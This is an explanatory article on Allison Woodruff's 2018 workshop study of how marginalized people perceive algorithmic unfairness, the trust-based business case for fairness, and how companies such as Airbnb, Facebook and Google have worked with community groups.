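# Allison Woodruff on trust, brand and community involvement in algorithmic fairness

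## What did Woodruff and her co-authors study, and what did they recommend?

Algorithmic fairness is the aim that automated systems should not treat or portray some people or groups unjustly. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) similarly describes fair treatment as treatment without discrimination based on sensitive characteristics, and notes that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum were already analyzing the fairness of computer systems in 1996.

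One example of algorithmic unfairness is a newspaper website that shows a man ads for high-paying jobs and a woman ads for low-wage work. An advertiser may be prejudiced, but this can also happen without anyone planning it. The system that picks the ads may have learned from data that reflect an unequal job market, or other advertisers' bids may have made one group of readers more expensive to reach. The result is unfair whatever the cause, because the woman doesn't hear about the better jobs.

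The newspaper case comes from *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, which Woodruff, Fox and two colleagues presented in April 2018 at CHI, a large annual conference on human-computer interaction. They wanted to know how people likely to be harmed by algorithmic systems feel about them, whom those people hold responsible, and what they expect companies to do.

Allison Woodruff, the lead author, is a user experience researcher at Google who has a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley and previously worked at the Palo Alto Research Center and Intel, according to the program entry for her 2018 conference talk *Public Perception of Algorithmic Fairness*. She has since continued to work on related subjects. Google Research's page *Reena Jana*, which profiles a colleague, lists two 2026 publications that Woodruff co-wrote, one on frameworks for responsible AI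 and one on trust in generative AI.

Very little research had addressed these questions before. Woodruff and her colleagues discuss one exception, a 2017 survey in which Angelisa Plane and co-authors showed a broad US sample scenarios where an advertiser used race to target a job ad. Almost half of the respondents called the problem moderate or severe. Woodruff's team spoke with far fewer people, but at much greater length and about several kinds of unfairness.

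### The workshops

The fieldwork ran from July to September 2016 in the San Francisco Bay Area. The team recruited 44 adults through a research recruitment firm's screening survey and paid them at or above the local living wage. They divided the participants into five workshops. Two were for people of low socioeconomic status. One was for Black or African American women, one for Black, African American or mixed-race men and women, and one for Hispanic or Latinx men and women.

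For the two low-income workshops, a participant's household had to earn less than the living wage for its home county, adjusted for the number of adults, earners and dependent children. Participants could have taken up to four years of college courses but could not hold an associate's or bachelor's degree. Because the living wage is above the official poverty line, these workshops could include working people whom government statistics would not count as poor. Across all five workshops, participants' jobs included transit driver, line cook, retail manager, correctional officer and theater assistant. The researchers estimated that the marginalized populations they drew on make up roughly 40 to 50 percent of the United States.

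Each workshop lasted five hours and had between 6 and 11 participants. Two researchers led the discussion and a visual anthropologist documented it. The team adapted the opening icebreaker from the "Invisible Knapsack", an exercise by the anti-racism scholar Peggy McIntosh, to get people talking about discrimination, power and privilege without confrontation. The researchers then briefly explained what algorithms are and how they can be unfair. They asked whether anyone had heard of this or experienced it, and most had not. After a meal, the group discussed three scenarios, which took up most of the day.

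The newspaper job ads came first. Behind that scenario was a real experiment from 2015, in which simulated male visitors to the Times of India website were more likely than simulated female ones to see an ad for a coaching service aimed at executives earning over $200,000. The next scenario concerned predictive search, the feature that proposes search terms while a user is still typing. Here the suggestions could be read as stereotyping Black men and children as criminals, a case that the researchers took from an article by the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble. In the last one, an online restaurant review and map application left out businesses in neighborhoods with high crime rates. (The inspiration for that was an episode of the television drama *The Good Wife*.)

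These are quite different wrongs. The woman reading the newspaper loses a chance at a job, and the restaurant owner who is missing from the map loses customers. The search suggestions insult a whole group in front of everyone who types the name, but they need not cause any particular person a loss of that kind. Woodruff and her co-authors deliberately chose varied scenarios because they expected people's judgments to depend heavily on context.

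The researchers followed the same routine for every scenario. One of them described the case, the group gave its first reactions, and the researchers sometimes complicated the case by suggesting another possible cause. Each participant then spent ten minutes alone, imagining they were a decision-maker at a technology company who had to respond. They could draw, write a story or perform their answer. Afterwards the group discussed the results, going around the table.

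The exercise borrows from participatory design, a tradition in which the people a system will affect help to design it, but the participants' ideas were not intended for a product. Woodruff and her co-authors describe the workshop as a research instrument, a way to learn how people perceive unfairness and how they might build platforms differently. The role also assumes that a company has a decision to make, which may have nudged participants toward expecting companies to act. Even so, a minority argued that in some cases a company could not or should not step in, for example because of free expression.

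After the workshops, the team held follow-up interviews of about an hour with 11 participants who had seemed particularly engaged. The researchers then reviewed the transcripts and video, grouped quotations and clips by theme, and revised the groupings until a small number of categories remained. This method suits a subject where nobody yet knows what people think. It does not yield percentages, so the paper reports its findings in words like "most", "many" and "a few". One theme was user trust, meaning a user's confidence that a company or product will treat them well. Participants said that a company's handling of unfairness could strengthen or damage their trust.

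### How far the evidence reaches

Woodruff and her colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and not statistically representative. They present the findings as a close look at these 44 people and don't generalize to Black, Hispanic or low-income Americans as a whole. They also acknowledge that they gathered no data from more privileged people, so the study can't show whether the reactions are particular to marginalized groups or whether well-paid white graduates, for example, would have been just as angry.

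In the sessions, the researchers said "algorithmic discrimination" and avoided "fairness", because experience at Google suggested that research participants may understand "fairness" too narrowly, as equal shares and not justice. They concede that this term and their choice of scenarios may have influenced the answers. The term probably did, at least somewhat, since "discrimination" already names a wrong and participants had done an icebreaker on privilege and power before they heard about algorithms. Their strong feelings were surely real, since most of them had long experience of discrimination, but a neutral description of ad targeting might have drawn a milder response.

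The last limitation the authors list is that the research team consisted only of college-educated European-Americans. They acknowledge that their interpretations may lack context or nuance that a more diverse team would have had. This matters because the paper's main output is its themes, which in a study of this type are the researchers' own reading of what people said.

The workshops took place at a Google location, and the participants knew that Google was involved. The paper reports this in its description of the method but does not list it as a limitation. Two of the four authors worked at Google, and a third gave it as one of her two affiliations. People may be politer about a company when they are sitting in its building. They may also talk about it more than they otherwise would, and Google does come up often in the quotations. The results on trust are the most exposed to these effects,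 but it is hard to say in which direction.

### Three best practices

The authors thought regulators, lawmakers and the press could all use their findings. They addressed their recommendations to companies across the technology sector, on the grounds that companies sit closest to the technical problems and can diagnose faults that outsiders would struggle to reach. The paper sets out three best practices, in these words:

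1. "Include fairness as a value in product design and development."
2. "Design user studies that accommodate diverse perspectives" and, when testing products with users, "include members of traditionally marginalized populations".
3. "Engage with community groups and advocates to collaboratively develop solutions."

Woodruff and her co-authors say companies can include fairness as a value by considering it throughout the life of a product, much as they do with privacy. They suggest that companies use diverse data to train machine learning models, make sure designers know about inequalities in their own systems so that they can consider what to do, and include diverse populations in user testing. For the step about designers, the paper cites, among other work, research which found that the mobile game Pokémon GO gave an advantage to urban, white, non-Hispanic populations, potentially by drawing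 more tourist business to their neighborhoods.

These steps do not come directly from the workshops. Participants rarely or never mentioned unrepresentative training data as a cause of unfairness. Many attributed unfairness to the programmers, whom they pictured as mostly privileged white men with little understanding of other people's lives, and thought more diverse hiring would help. The three best practices do not include hiring, and Woodruff and her co-authors do not explain why, which is a little odd in a paper about listening to these participants.

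The workshops do support the more general point that participants cared about fairness, expected a lot of companies, and were disappointed when companies failed to act, even if the bias came from somewhere else. From this, Woodruff and her colleagues predict that building fairness into products is likely to bring measurable gains in user trust and engagement, though they measured neither.

They also advise companies to act early. Public opinion on the subject was still forming, they argue, and fairness problems can take a long time to fix, especially in an organization that has no process for dealing with them, so a company that waits for outside pressure will start late. As an example of such pressure, the paper mentions the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was about to take effect in 2018 and has an article on automated decisions about individuals. They recommend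 the other two practices because fairness problems are complex, and they doubted that companies could work out good solutions without careful user research and outside help.

### Trust, brand and explanation

The paper makes a business case for fairness, arguing that a company should pursue it because doing so also serves the company's own interests. The authors do not offer this as a substitute for ethics. They say some readers will want arguments that might persuade a company, and they compare their approach to *Green to Gold*, a 2006 book that argued that environmentally sustainable practices can also be profitable.

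Brand plays a very small part in this argument. The phrase "brand risk" occurs once, in the introduction, where Woodruff and her co-authors list it with moral imperatives, legal requirements and the risk of regulation as reasons companies already had for caring about fairness. To these they add user trust, which they call an "important but understudied pragmatic incentive". Trust and brand are related but can change separately, since a person who has never used a product can think worse of its maker after a scandal, and a loyal user can lose confidence in a product over something that never reaches the news. The workshops dealt with people's relationships to companies and products they knew, so what people said there is evidence about trust, but showing that unfairness damages a brand in the eyes of the wider public would require other evidence.

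The three practices do not include explaining algorithmic systems to the public either. Woodruff and her co-authors found that the idea of algorithmic unfairness was new to most participants, but they did not recommend that companies explain it. They came closest when they remarked, in describing their method, that discussions like those in the workshops could inform future communication with diverse users.

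### The talk and the magazine article

Woodruff also spoke about the research at Enigma, a security and privacy conference in Santa Clara, California, on January 17, 2018, three months before the CHI conference. In her abstract, she described the study of the same 44 participants and concluded that improving fairness benefits society and individuals and "can also enhance user trust". This claim is slightly bolder than the observation that participants linked fairness and trust, because it is about the effect of actually improving fairness. She also promised steps that companies and other organizations could take to include fairness as a value in product design and development, which is the first of the paper's three practices. The abstract doesn't mention brand or community groups.

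In 2019 Woodruff wrote "10 things you should know about algorithmic fairness" for *Interactions*, a magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The computer science bibliography dblp lists her as the sole author and the length as five pages. ACM's reading guide *Why Algorithmic Fairness?* (2020) describes the article as her perspective on ten things that define the problem, meant to clear up misconceptions and give practical guidance. It gives predictive policing, child welfare and the online housing market as examples of areas where biased systems can do serious harm. The description does not mention brand or communication with the public.

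The same year, Woodruff and eight co-authors published "Putting Fairness Principles into Practice", which comes closer to showing how an engineer might treat fairness as a value in product development. According to ACM Selects, it is a case study of a classification system in use. The team started from equality of opportunity, a standard that requires a classifier to recognize people who merit a favorable decision at the same rate in every group. They developed a variant, conditional equality, that accounts for differences in how the groups' data are distributed, and a training method to improve the model on that measure. They showed that the method worked on a real product.

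## Does perceived unfairness cost a company trust and reputation?

Some participants in the 2018 study took the offensive search suggestions personally because they liked Google. One had come to depend on Google, calling it "my lifeline almost", and thought this might explain why they were more offended: "It's like, come on, Google. I thought we were better than that." Another expected facts from "such a great company" and did not want their child to find stereotypes there. Woodruff and colleagues describe people feeling betrayed, disappointed and angry when a company they trusted showed them prejudice.

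Trust could also rise. During one follow-up interview, the researchers mentioned that Google had banned ads for payday loans, which are small, expensive loans that fall due within weeks. The participant was delighted, said Google was "taking my feelings into consideration", and felt less need to watch over a son's shoulder while he searched. The same person had already complained of being "constantly bombarded" with offers of low-income loans and credit cards.

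Woodruff and her co-authors conclude from reactions like this that protecting people from unfairness "greatly enhanced user trust". They quote only one such reaction, which is weak evidence for so strong a claim. The ban was also easy to understand, since it simply refused a category of advertising. A company that quietly evens out its error rates between groups may not earn the same gratitude.

### What participants expected of companies

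Participants often thought the prejudice came from outside the company, from the news media or from what other people typed and clicked. Most still expected the company to do something about it, and many thought this would be easy. One said people at these companies "can make the change tonight if they wanted to".

Participants tended to hold search engines to the standards of journalism, wanting careful fact-checking and proven facts rather than opinion. Many said predictive search should not suggest anything negative about an individual, particularly a child. A few wanted positive information alongside the negative, so that readers could make up their own minds.

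Participants also saw the search engine's autocomplete suggestions as statements by the company, even if they only reflected what other users had typed. Some thought the feature encouraged hateful searches, and that anyone who wanted such material should "have to spell it out". On this view, a company that does nothing about prejudiced suggestions is endorsing them.

Some participants disagreed. One said "The problem is us" and would not blame Google for a machine that counts clicks. Others thought companies should respect free speech, companies should not censor credible news, users shape what they see through their own choices, or no workable fix existed. Woodruff and her colleagues report that these views were less common and tended to come up in specific situations.

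Many participants also pictured algorithmic systems as small and simple, and proposed that employees or users check the content by hand. A company that hopes to earn trust could therefore put serious effort into automated methods, the only kind that will work at its scale, and still disappoint people who imagined an editor reading every suggestion.

### The business case, step by step

Fairness pays in the way Woodruff and her colleagues suggest only if users notice the unfairness, blame the company for it, and lose enough trust to use the product less or buy from someone else. Acting on fairness must also keep or win back enough of these users to justify the cost.

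The workshops support the middle of this chain, since participants blamed companies and said they trusted them less. But these were feelings expressed in a discussion, and the abstract's claim that fairness "could substantially affect" trust is suitably careful. The researchers didn't measure behavior, so they can't say whether anyone who felt betrayed by Google searched with it less afterward. Someone who calls a product a lifeline may well keep using it even when angry with it.

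The study gives little reason to expect users to notice unfairness. The idea of algorithmic unfairness was new to most participants, and when discussing small statistical biases, they mostly saw them as natural imperfection. One said, "It sounds fine to me". But a skewed ad system does harm through statistical differences in who sees which ads, and a woman who never sees the ad for a better job doesn't know she has anything to object to. A company that cares about fairness only for the sake of trust therefore has a good reason to remove an offensive search suggestion, but much less reason to fix the ads.

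Woodruff and her co-authors had no figures to show that fairness is profitable, despite their comparison with *Green to Gold*. They suggested that future research look at which concrete improvements build and maintain trust.

### How many people object?

A larger survey on race-targeted job ads gives some idea of how widely people share the participants' concern. In *Exploring User Perceptions of Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising*, Plane, Redmiles and colleagues (2017) questioned 2,086 people across a pilot and a main survey. Only 44 percent were moderately or very concerned, even when researchers spelled out the discrimination.

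Plane's master's thesis, *Reactions Regarding Online Discrimination and Ad Profiles* (2017), describes the same surveys in more detail. In the main survey, 924 respondents read about a local technology firm that hired an advertising network to place a job ad on a news website, where people of one race saw the ad more often than others. In some versions the targeting used race directly, and in others it used online behavior, such as members of one group visiting technology job sites more often. The researchers also varied whether the firm or the network made the decision, and whether a person or an algorithm did.

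The median respondent called direct targeting by race a moderate problem and targeting by behavior a minor one. This matters for the business case because a system that learns from people's browsing can produce the same racial gap without anyone choosing it, and the public seems more willing to excuse that. The workshop participants were less forgiving and thought it very unfair to personalize ads using the behavior of other people with similar characteristics.

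Other results give the argument more support. Woodruff and her colleagues point out that many of Plane's respondents held both the advertiser and the network responsible, whichever one the scenario blamed, and that Black respondents rated the problem as more severe. Respondents' opinions also didn't depend on whether a human or an algorithm was behind the discrimination. Plane and colleagues concluded that companies might not calm the public by blaming their algorithms.

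### Do people forgive an algorithm?

Later experiments suggest that blaming the algorithm might help a company after all. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies of gender discrimination in hiring. Participants typically read about a technology company where either a human resources specialist or an algorithm rated applicants and marked women down. The researchers expected less anger at the algorithm because people would be less likely to think it disliked women.

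Four of the studies are most directly relevant to companies. Ratings run from 0 to 100, except in study 6, where they run from 1 to 7.

| Study | Participants analyzed | What they rated | Human | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 458 in the US | Outrage at the company before news of discrimination | 11.4 | 23.6 |
| 3 | Same people | Outrage at the company afterwards | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| 4 | 211 in the US, in two groups | Negative view of a company that hired few women | 59.7 | 54.4 |
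| 4 | Same 211 | Positive view of a company that hired many women | 50.8 | 41.9 |
| 6 | 783 in the US and Canada, in four groups | Outrage at the discrimination | 5.85 | 5.52 |
| 8 | 225 men in the US and Canada | Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 66.6 | 49.1 |

The gap between human and algorithm is largest for legal liability. Some of that gap makes sense, because the question concerned a type of lawsuit that requires proof of intent, and it is odd to say that a rating system intended anything. In study 4, the gap is small, about five points, when the company discriminated.

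Study 3 most directly addresses how unfairness harms a company, because it measured outrage at the company both before and after people learned about the discrimination. Across both versions, average outrage rose from about 18 to 62. People disliked the use of an algorithm from the start, so their outrage at the company that used one began higher and rose less. Once they knew about the discrimination, they were about equally outraged at the two companies, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

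The difference in outrage at the discrimination itself was also hard to detect. In studies 2 and 6, the first batch of participants showed no significant difference in outrage between discrimination by a human and by an algorithm. Bigman and colleagues then publicly registered a plan to recruit more people, and they found a significant difference in the larger samples. Several replications found the same effect, so it is probably real, but it is modest in most of these tests.

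In study 4, the company that used an algorithm also got less credit for hiring many women than the company that relied on a person. This weakens the business case, which depends on customers rewarding good behavior. Even the second company drew only lukewarm approval, perhaps because some readers thought it was also unfair that its specialist had "systematically evaluated women more positively" than men.

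The identity of the programmers mattered more than the use of an algorithm. In study 6, participants who read that the hiring software came from a company known for hostility to women had an average outrage score of 5.83, almost the same as for a human culprit. The average was 4.96 among those who read that it came from a company founded by women, with equal pay and equal numbers of male and female programmers. This fits the workshop participants' belief that more diverse hiring would help. But the software discriminated in every version of the story, so a company could use a diverse team to soften criticism without making its product fairer.

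### Errors and brands

Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, studied the brand more directly. They ran eight main experiments on what they call brand harm crises, in which a company's mistake hurts consumers or clashes with the values they expect of the company. Their explanation, which resembles Bigman's, is that people see an algorithm as less able to intend and to act than a person, so they hold it less responsible for the harm and are somewhat more lenient toward the brand as well.

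In a preliminary study with 403 people, an investment company lost its customers' money. Attitudes to the brand averaged 4.55 if an algorithm had made the error and 3.63 if a manager had. When the company made no error, the averages were 5.55 with algorithms and 5.31 with human employees. The brand therefore looked about a point worse after an algorithm's mistake than with no mistake at all. (The paper reports no significant overall effect of error, which is hard to reconcile with averages this far apart.)

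In one of the main experiments, which involved prejudice, an electronics retailer had advertised a Covid-19 fundraising campaign with a headline about destroying "the Chinese Virus", then apologized and changed it. The 157 participants could donate some of their $1.50 payment to the World Health Organization through the retailer. They gave an average of 21 cents if an algorithm had designed the ad and 8 cents if managers had. In another experiment, an online platform had given poor couples bad financial advice. People offered the platform about 3.2 suggestions for career advice if an algorithm had made the mistake and 2.5 if an employee had.

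These experiments are valuable because they record what people did. But they can't show how much an offense harms a company, because they compare one kind of culprit with another. Without a group that read about an inoffensive campaign, there is no way to tell whether 21 cents was a punishment or what people would have given anyway.

Srinivasan and Abi also found that consumers reacted more harshly to an algorithm's error when the algorithm had human characteristics such as a name, learned by itself, did a task that was a matter of opinion, or interacted with the user. Predictive search learns from what people type and responds to every keystroke, so consumers might show Google little of the usual leniency for its errors. A chatbot with a name can meet all four conditions. The evidence on human characteristics is mixed, however. In Bigman's study 7, describing an algorithm as humanlike made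 people see more prejudice in it but did not change their outrage.

### Whose outrage?

People still reacted, though more mildly, and most of these experiments did not seek out those with the most reason to react. Bigman and colleagues say they studied people whom the discrimination did not affect. For the liability study, they deliberately recruited only men. Woodruff's team instead sought out people likely to be discriminated against.

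Reactions may depend on the respondent's gender. In a British replication with about 1,500 people, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. The difference among women was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance. Bigman and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and it is weak evidence.

A possible reason comes from the workshops, where some participants saw algorithmic unfairness as the latest form of the unfairness they had known all their lives. One reasoned that an algorithm takes work to build, so there must be "people in the world that want it to be that way". This participant took the use of an algorithm as evidence that somebody intended the unfairness, which is the reverse of the leniency that Bigman's team found.

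### From distrust to lost business

The Apple Card shows how quickly a complaint about fairness can become a problem for a brand. Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the credit card in August 2019. Srinivasan and Abi recount that users noticed it offered women lower credit limits than men of equal or lower financial standing, and that New York's Department of Financial Services announced an investigation. In 2021 the department reported that it had found no unlawful discrimination, but by then the accusation had been attached to the card for more than a year. Perceived unfairness can evidently hurt a company whether or not a regulator later agrees, so making a system legally fair does not fully protect its owner. Srinivasan and Abi don't say how many customers Apple or Goldman Sachs lost over the affair.

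Unlike credit card customers, job applicants can't take their business elsewhere, because the employer chooses the screening software. They may never learn that it marked them down. A couple of workshop participants described computer systems they believed had made unfair decisions about jobs and scholarships. Their distrust doesn't hurt the software's maker unless the employer shares it. Other people might apply pressure for them, but only if they find out about the unfairness. Bigman and colleagues cite earlier research linking discrimination by companies to boycotts and higher staff turnover. For systems like these, the argument from user trust is weakest where the harm is greatest, so the case for fairness has to rest on law and ethics.

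Acting on fairness can also displease users. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies in which people often preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones, even when they knew about the bias. Woodruff and her co-authors predicted gains in both trust and engagement, but a company might get one without the other.

### Do companies behave as if fairness pays?

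Companies do worry about their reputations. Srinivasan and Abi cite a 2017 survey in which 78 percent of chief marketing officers were concerned about the threat algorithm errors posed to their brands. They also note that Microsoft in 2018 and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2019 first warned in their annual reports that flawed algorithms could harm their brands and financial performance.

Engineers do not seem to feel that concern strongly. Yan and colleagues interviewed 11 people who build recommender systems, the software that selects which products or posts a user sees, at seven companies that each serve over a billion customers a year. All 11 said their companies had a fairness team, under various names, but they spent 10 percent of their own time or less on fairness. One said the negative effects of a previous employer's platform were "not so 'bad'" and that "we don't have the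 incentive" to spend half the time on removing bias. Another wanted more time for fairness but accepted that improving "important" metrics had more impact from the organization's point of view.

If managers at these companies believed that fairness attracted users, they would presumably have counted it among the important metrics. The interviews date from 2022, and the 11 engineers may not know what their executives think. But the engineers who agreed to talk were probably more interested in fairness than their colleagues, so typical engineers may spend even less time on it.

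Yan and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that staff who want support for responsible AI often have to connect fairness to explicit business or product goals. This partly supports Woodruff's approach, since user trust gives these employees a business reason to offer. The engineers talked more about conscience. One found the work tiring but "the right thing to do", and said that published discussions of unfairness, such as those about the criminal risk-assessment tool COMPAS, had greatly shaped this view.

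Most of the engineers said they could decide for themselves whether to act on the fairness team's feedback. One said a request to drop a single feature would normally go through, while anything that took a lot of work would need "another broader discussion". The engineers treated legal advice differently, and a colleague said that when the legal team said no, "then it is a clear 'no'".

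## How should companies involve the communities their systems affect?

If engineers can set aside advice from their own company's fairness team, people outside the company will have even more trouble being heard. Woodruff and colleagues want companies both to do research with members of marginalized groups and to work jointly with community groups and advocates. In a user study, the company chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. A civil rights organization can object to the questions, and it can go to the press or to court if the company ignores it.

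### Why individuals and organizations?

The case for research rests on how much people's opinions varied. Woodruff and her co-authors found that these depended on the details of the scenario, the person, whose position they were considering, and whether they took fairness to mean an equal split or social justice. This may be why studies sometimes disagree. For example, most workshop participants trusted human decisions more than algorithmic ones, while Plane's survey respondents judged discrimination the same way whether a person or an algorithm caused it.

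Woodruff's team warns that research can mislead when participants are given no context. Someone who tells a survey that personalized ads are fine might answer differently after hearing about a woman who sees only low-wage jobs. The team advises researchers to plan for what participants already know and believe, so that everyone can take part. It also suggests ethnographic research in some cases, to learn what people value and then work out what that implies for the technology. This advice is sensible because a company can act on what people value even when it can't adopt their solution. The participants' idea of checking content by hand wouldn't work on a large platform, but a company can act on the wish behind it, that a search engine should not insult children.

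User testing may still miss how a group as a whole sees a problem. Woodruff and her co-authors argue that community groups and their leaders are used to weighing consequences for society and speaking for their constituents. Participants also tended to shrug off small statistical biases. An organization that hears from thousands of people is better placed to notice when such biases add up, which is another reason to involve community groups, though not one the authors give.

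Someone has to decide which organizations speak for a community. The 44 participants disagreed about free speech and about who was to blame, so any group claiming to represent them all would fail to represent some of them. Woodruff and her colleagues do not discuss how a company should choose its partners, and a company choosing on its own may well pick the organizations friendliest to it.

### Participatory design and its unions

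The workshops drew on a tradition that began with workers. Woodruff and her co-authors describe early projects from the 1980s that aimed to protect workers' autonomy and expertise as employers computerized skilled jobs. In one, the design scholar Pelle Ehn worked with a Scandinavian graphic designers' union on software that made better use of its members' skills than the programs management had introduced. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, trace the tradition back to Scandinavian workplaces in the 1970s.

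Woodruff's team also drew on the work of researchers in the public understanding of science, who argue that people should keep their say over technology even when they understand it differently from specialists. The team treated its participants as experts in how people experience technology in daily life, whose knowledge was different from an engineer's but no less valuable.

That is a respectful way to run a workshop, but it gave the participants little power. Unlike a union, which can bargain with an employer, they only imagined being decision-makers. They said playing the role was empowering, but the paper reports no decision they made and no product that changed because of their ideas. Woodruff and her co-authors hoped the discussions would inform technology and policy, which left it to other people to act on them.

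### Airbnb and the booking gap

The paper names three companies that had already worked with community groups. Of these, Airbnb, the home rental platform, has published the most about what followed. The discrimination on Airbnb came largely from its hosts. Woodruff and her colleagues cite an experiment by Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Daniel Svirsky that found hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names. Some workshop participants knew of this discrimination. When a researcher asked what Airbnb should do, one laughed and said the company had needed a former US attorney general, Eric Holder, "to handle the racism of Airbnb".

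In 2020 Airbnb launched Project Lighthouse, a tool it developed with civil rights and privacy organizations to measure racial disparities. According to Fortune (2022), the company uses first names and profile photos to infer how others would perceive a guest's race. It then compares booking success rates, which measure how often guests get a confirmed booking after clicking "Reserve".

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that the success rate for guests perceived to be Black rose from 91.4 percent in 2021 to 94.8 percent in 2023. For guests perceived to be white, it rose from 94.1 to 96.2 percent, so the gap narrowed from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

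The improvement looks smaller if one counts failed bookings. In 2021, 8.6 percent of Black guests' attempts failed, compared with 5.9 percent of white guests' attempts, so a Black guest was about 46 percent more likely to fail. In 2023, the rates were 5.2 and 3.8 percent, and a Black guest was still about 37 percent more likely to fail. Both ways of measuring the improvement are correct, because the failure rate fell substantially for Black guests but also for white guests.

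Airbnb says that hiding a guest's photo until the host accepts the booking narrowed the gap only slightly. This is not surprising, since a name was enough to put hosts off in the experiment. Later, the company let more guests use Instant Book, which needs no approval from the host, and displayed pending requests more prominently so that fewer went unanswered. It also found that guests perceived to be Black or Latino had fewer reviews, which help guests get bookings, so it made it easier for people traveling on someone else's reservation to receive reviews. Most of these changes give prejudiced hosts fewer chances to act on their prejudice.

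Airbnb believes changes informed by Project Lighthouse supported hundreds of thousands of US bookings over two years. Laura Murphy, who has worked with the company on discrimination since 2016, calls the effort "good for business". This business case is simpler than Woodruff's, because an extra booking earns money whether or not the guest trusts Airbnb more.

It is harder to tell how much the community groups contributed. Airbnb thanks partners such as the NAACP and the Latino organization LULAC for guidance and feedback, but it doesn't name any change they proposed or stopped. The figures also come from the company and leave out people who gave up on Airbnb before trying to book. Complaints continue, and Michelle (2026), in *Atlanta Woman Sues Airbnb, After Alleged Denial To Rent*, reports on a Black woman who is suing the company and a property owner for discrimination, though one unproven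 allegation can't show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

### Facebook's ad targeting

Woodruff and her co-authors cite a change to Facebook's ad targeting as an example of a company working with community groups. Facebook used to let advertisers include or exclude people by "ethnic affinity", a label for users who seemed interested in content about a particular ethnic community. After heavy press criticism and a civil rights lawsuit, it agreed to stop advertisers from using the label in ads for housing, jobs and financial services.

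Speicher, Ali and colleagues (2018) note in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* that, despite the fix, Facebook was still accepting discriminatory ads half a year later. They also showed that an advertiser could discriminate without the label. They downloaded 7.5 million North Carolina voter records, which list race, and picked 10,000 Black voters at random. Then they uploaded these voters' names, locations and phone numbers to a Facebook tool that companies can use to advertise to their existing customers by matching such details to accounts.

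Facebook found about 6,300 people it could target and estimated that 82.5 percent of them were in the intended group. A list of white voters worked about as well, at 83.8 percent. The researchers ran no ads. The upload did not include anyone's race, so a rule against ethnic labels would not have applied.

Speicher and his co-authors proposed judging an ad by the audience it selects, whatever method the advertiser used. Among people for whom the ad is relevant, their measure divides the share of one group that the advertiser targets by the share of everyone else targeted. If an advertiser targets 20 percent of relevant Black users and 40 percent of other relevant users, the ratio is 0.5. The disparity is the larger of the ratio and its inverse, which here is 2. The researchers suggest calling an ad discriminatory if its disparity exceeds 1.25, in line with the "80 percent" rule of thumb for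 detecting discrimination in areas such as hiring.

Fair housing organizations, a labor union and individual users brought five legal actions against Facebook. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019), Facebook agreed to make anyone advertising housing, jobs or credit use a separate portal that did not allow targeting by age, gender or zip code. It also agreed to meet the plaintiffs regularly, develop staff training with the National Fair Housing Alliance, and let the plaintiffs test its ad platform. The right to test is probably the most valuable of these for a community group, because the group can check for itself what the company has changed.

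But advertisers only partly control who sees an ad. Facebook's algorithms choose among the people an advertiser has targeted, and in 2019 the company had promised only to study those algorithms for possible bias. In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta, Facebook's owner. According to the Justice Department's summary, the complaint alleged that the algorithms relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics when delivering housing ads. The department called the suit its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

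Meta settled within days. It paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for Meta, and agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" to reduce disparities in who sees housing ads. An outside firm, Guidehouse, reviewed whether the system met its targets, and the Justice Department said court oversight would last through June 27, 2026.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports experiments on this system with real ads. The system reduced disparities but raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget bought less exposure to housing opportunities. The settlement permits this. Showing one person the same ad five times counts as much as reaching five people, and Meta may close a gap by showing the ad to fewer people in the better-served group. The trade-off was avoidable, because the researchers' own method increased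 exposure for every group and cost advertisers less.

Community groups could be useful in decisions such as what to count. People looking for a home would probably care more about how many of them heard about a home than about how many times its ad appeared.

### Google's ad bans and the Berkeley workshop

The third precedent is Google's 2016 ban on payday loan ads, which greatly pleased one of Woodruff's interviewees. Woodruff and her co-authors say that Google worked with community groups on the policy. In 2018 the company also banned ads for bail bond services, which put up bail for defendants who can't afford it.

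None of the three precedents, as they stood in 2018, shows a community group helping to change how a machine learning system makes decisions. Airbnb was dealing with prejudiced hosts, Facebook took an option away from advertisers, and Google refused a type of ad. These are matters of policy, which a civil rights organization can discuss without engineers. The newspaper ads in Woodruff's first scenario could be unfair even if no policy was bad, and the paper gives no example of a partnership that solved that kind of problem.

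The Google bans came up again on June 15, 2018, at a workshop Woodruff co-organized at the University of California, Berkeley. *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018) describes a panel discussion of when a company should step in, for instance if a search engine promotes Holocaust denial. The panel concluded that partnering with civil society groups could give companies a sound basis for such decisions. It also acknowledged that users' interests conflict and that adjusting an algorithm raises concerns about corporate power.

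The workshop was an example of the problem. Google helped fund it, and 11 of the 14 panelists worked at Google or a university. Only one came from an advocacy group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. People from civil society may have spoken from the audience, but it was still mostly experts discussing whom else to consult.

Another panel dealt with "flagging", which lets users report offensive content. Flagging takes little time, and a large platform can process the reports efficiently. But Burrell and colleagues argue that it mainly has users enforce the company's rules, with little chance of changing them. It also can't catch most unfairness in how a system distributes opportunities, because users can't see what everyone else was offered, just as employees usually don't know their colleagues' salaries.

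The panel thought it fairer to rely on allies and organized groups to report a system's mistakes, because otherwise the people who suffer most from those mistakes would also have to do most of the reporting. One such group is HeartMob, whose volunteers support women facing harassment online. The panel also suggested paying outsiders who find unfairness, as companies already pay people who report security flaws.

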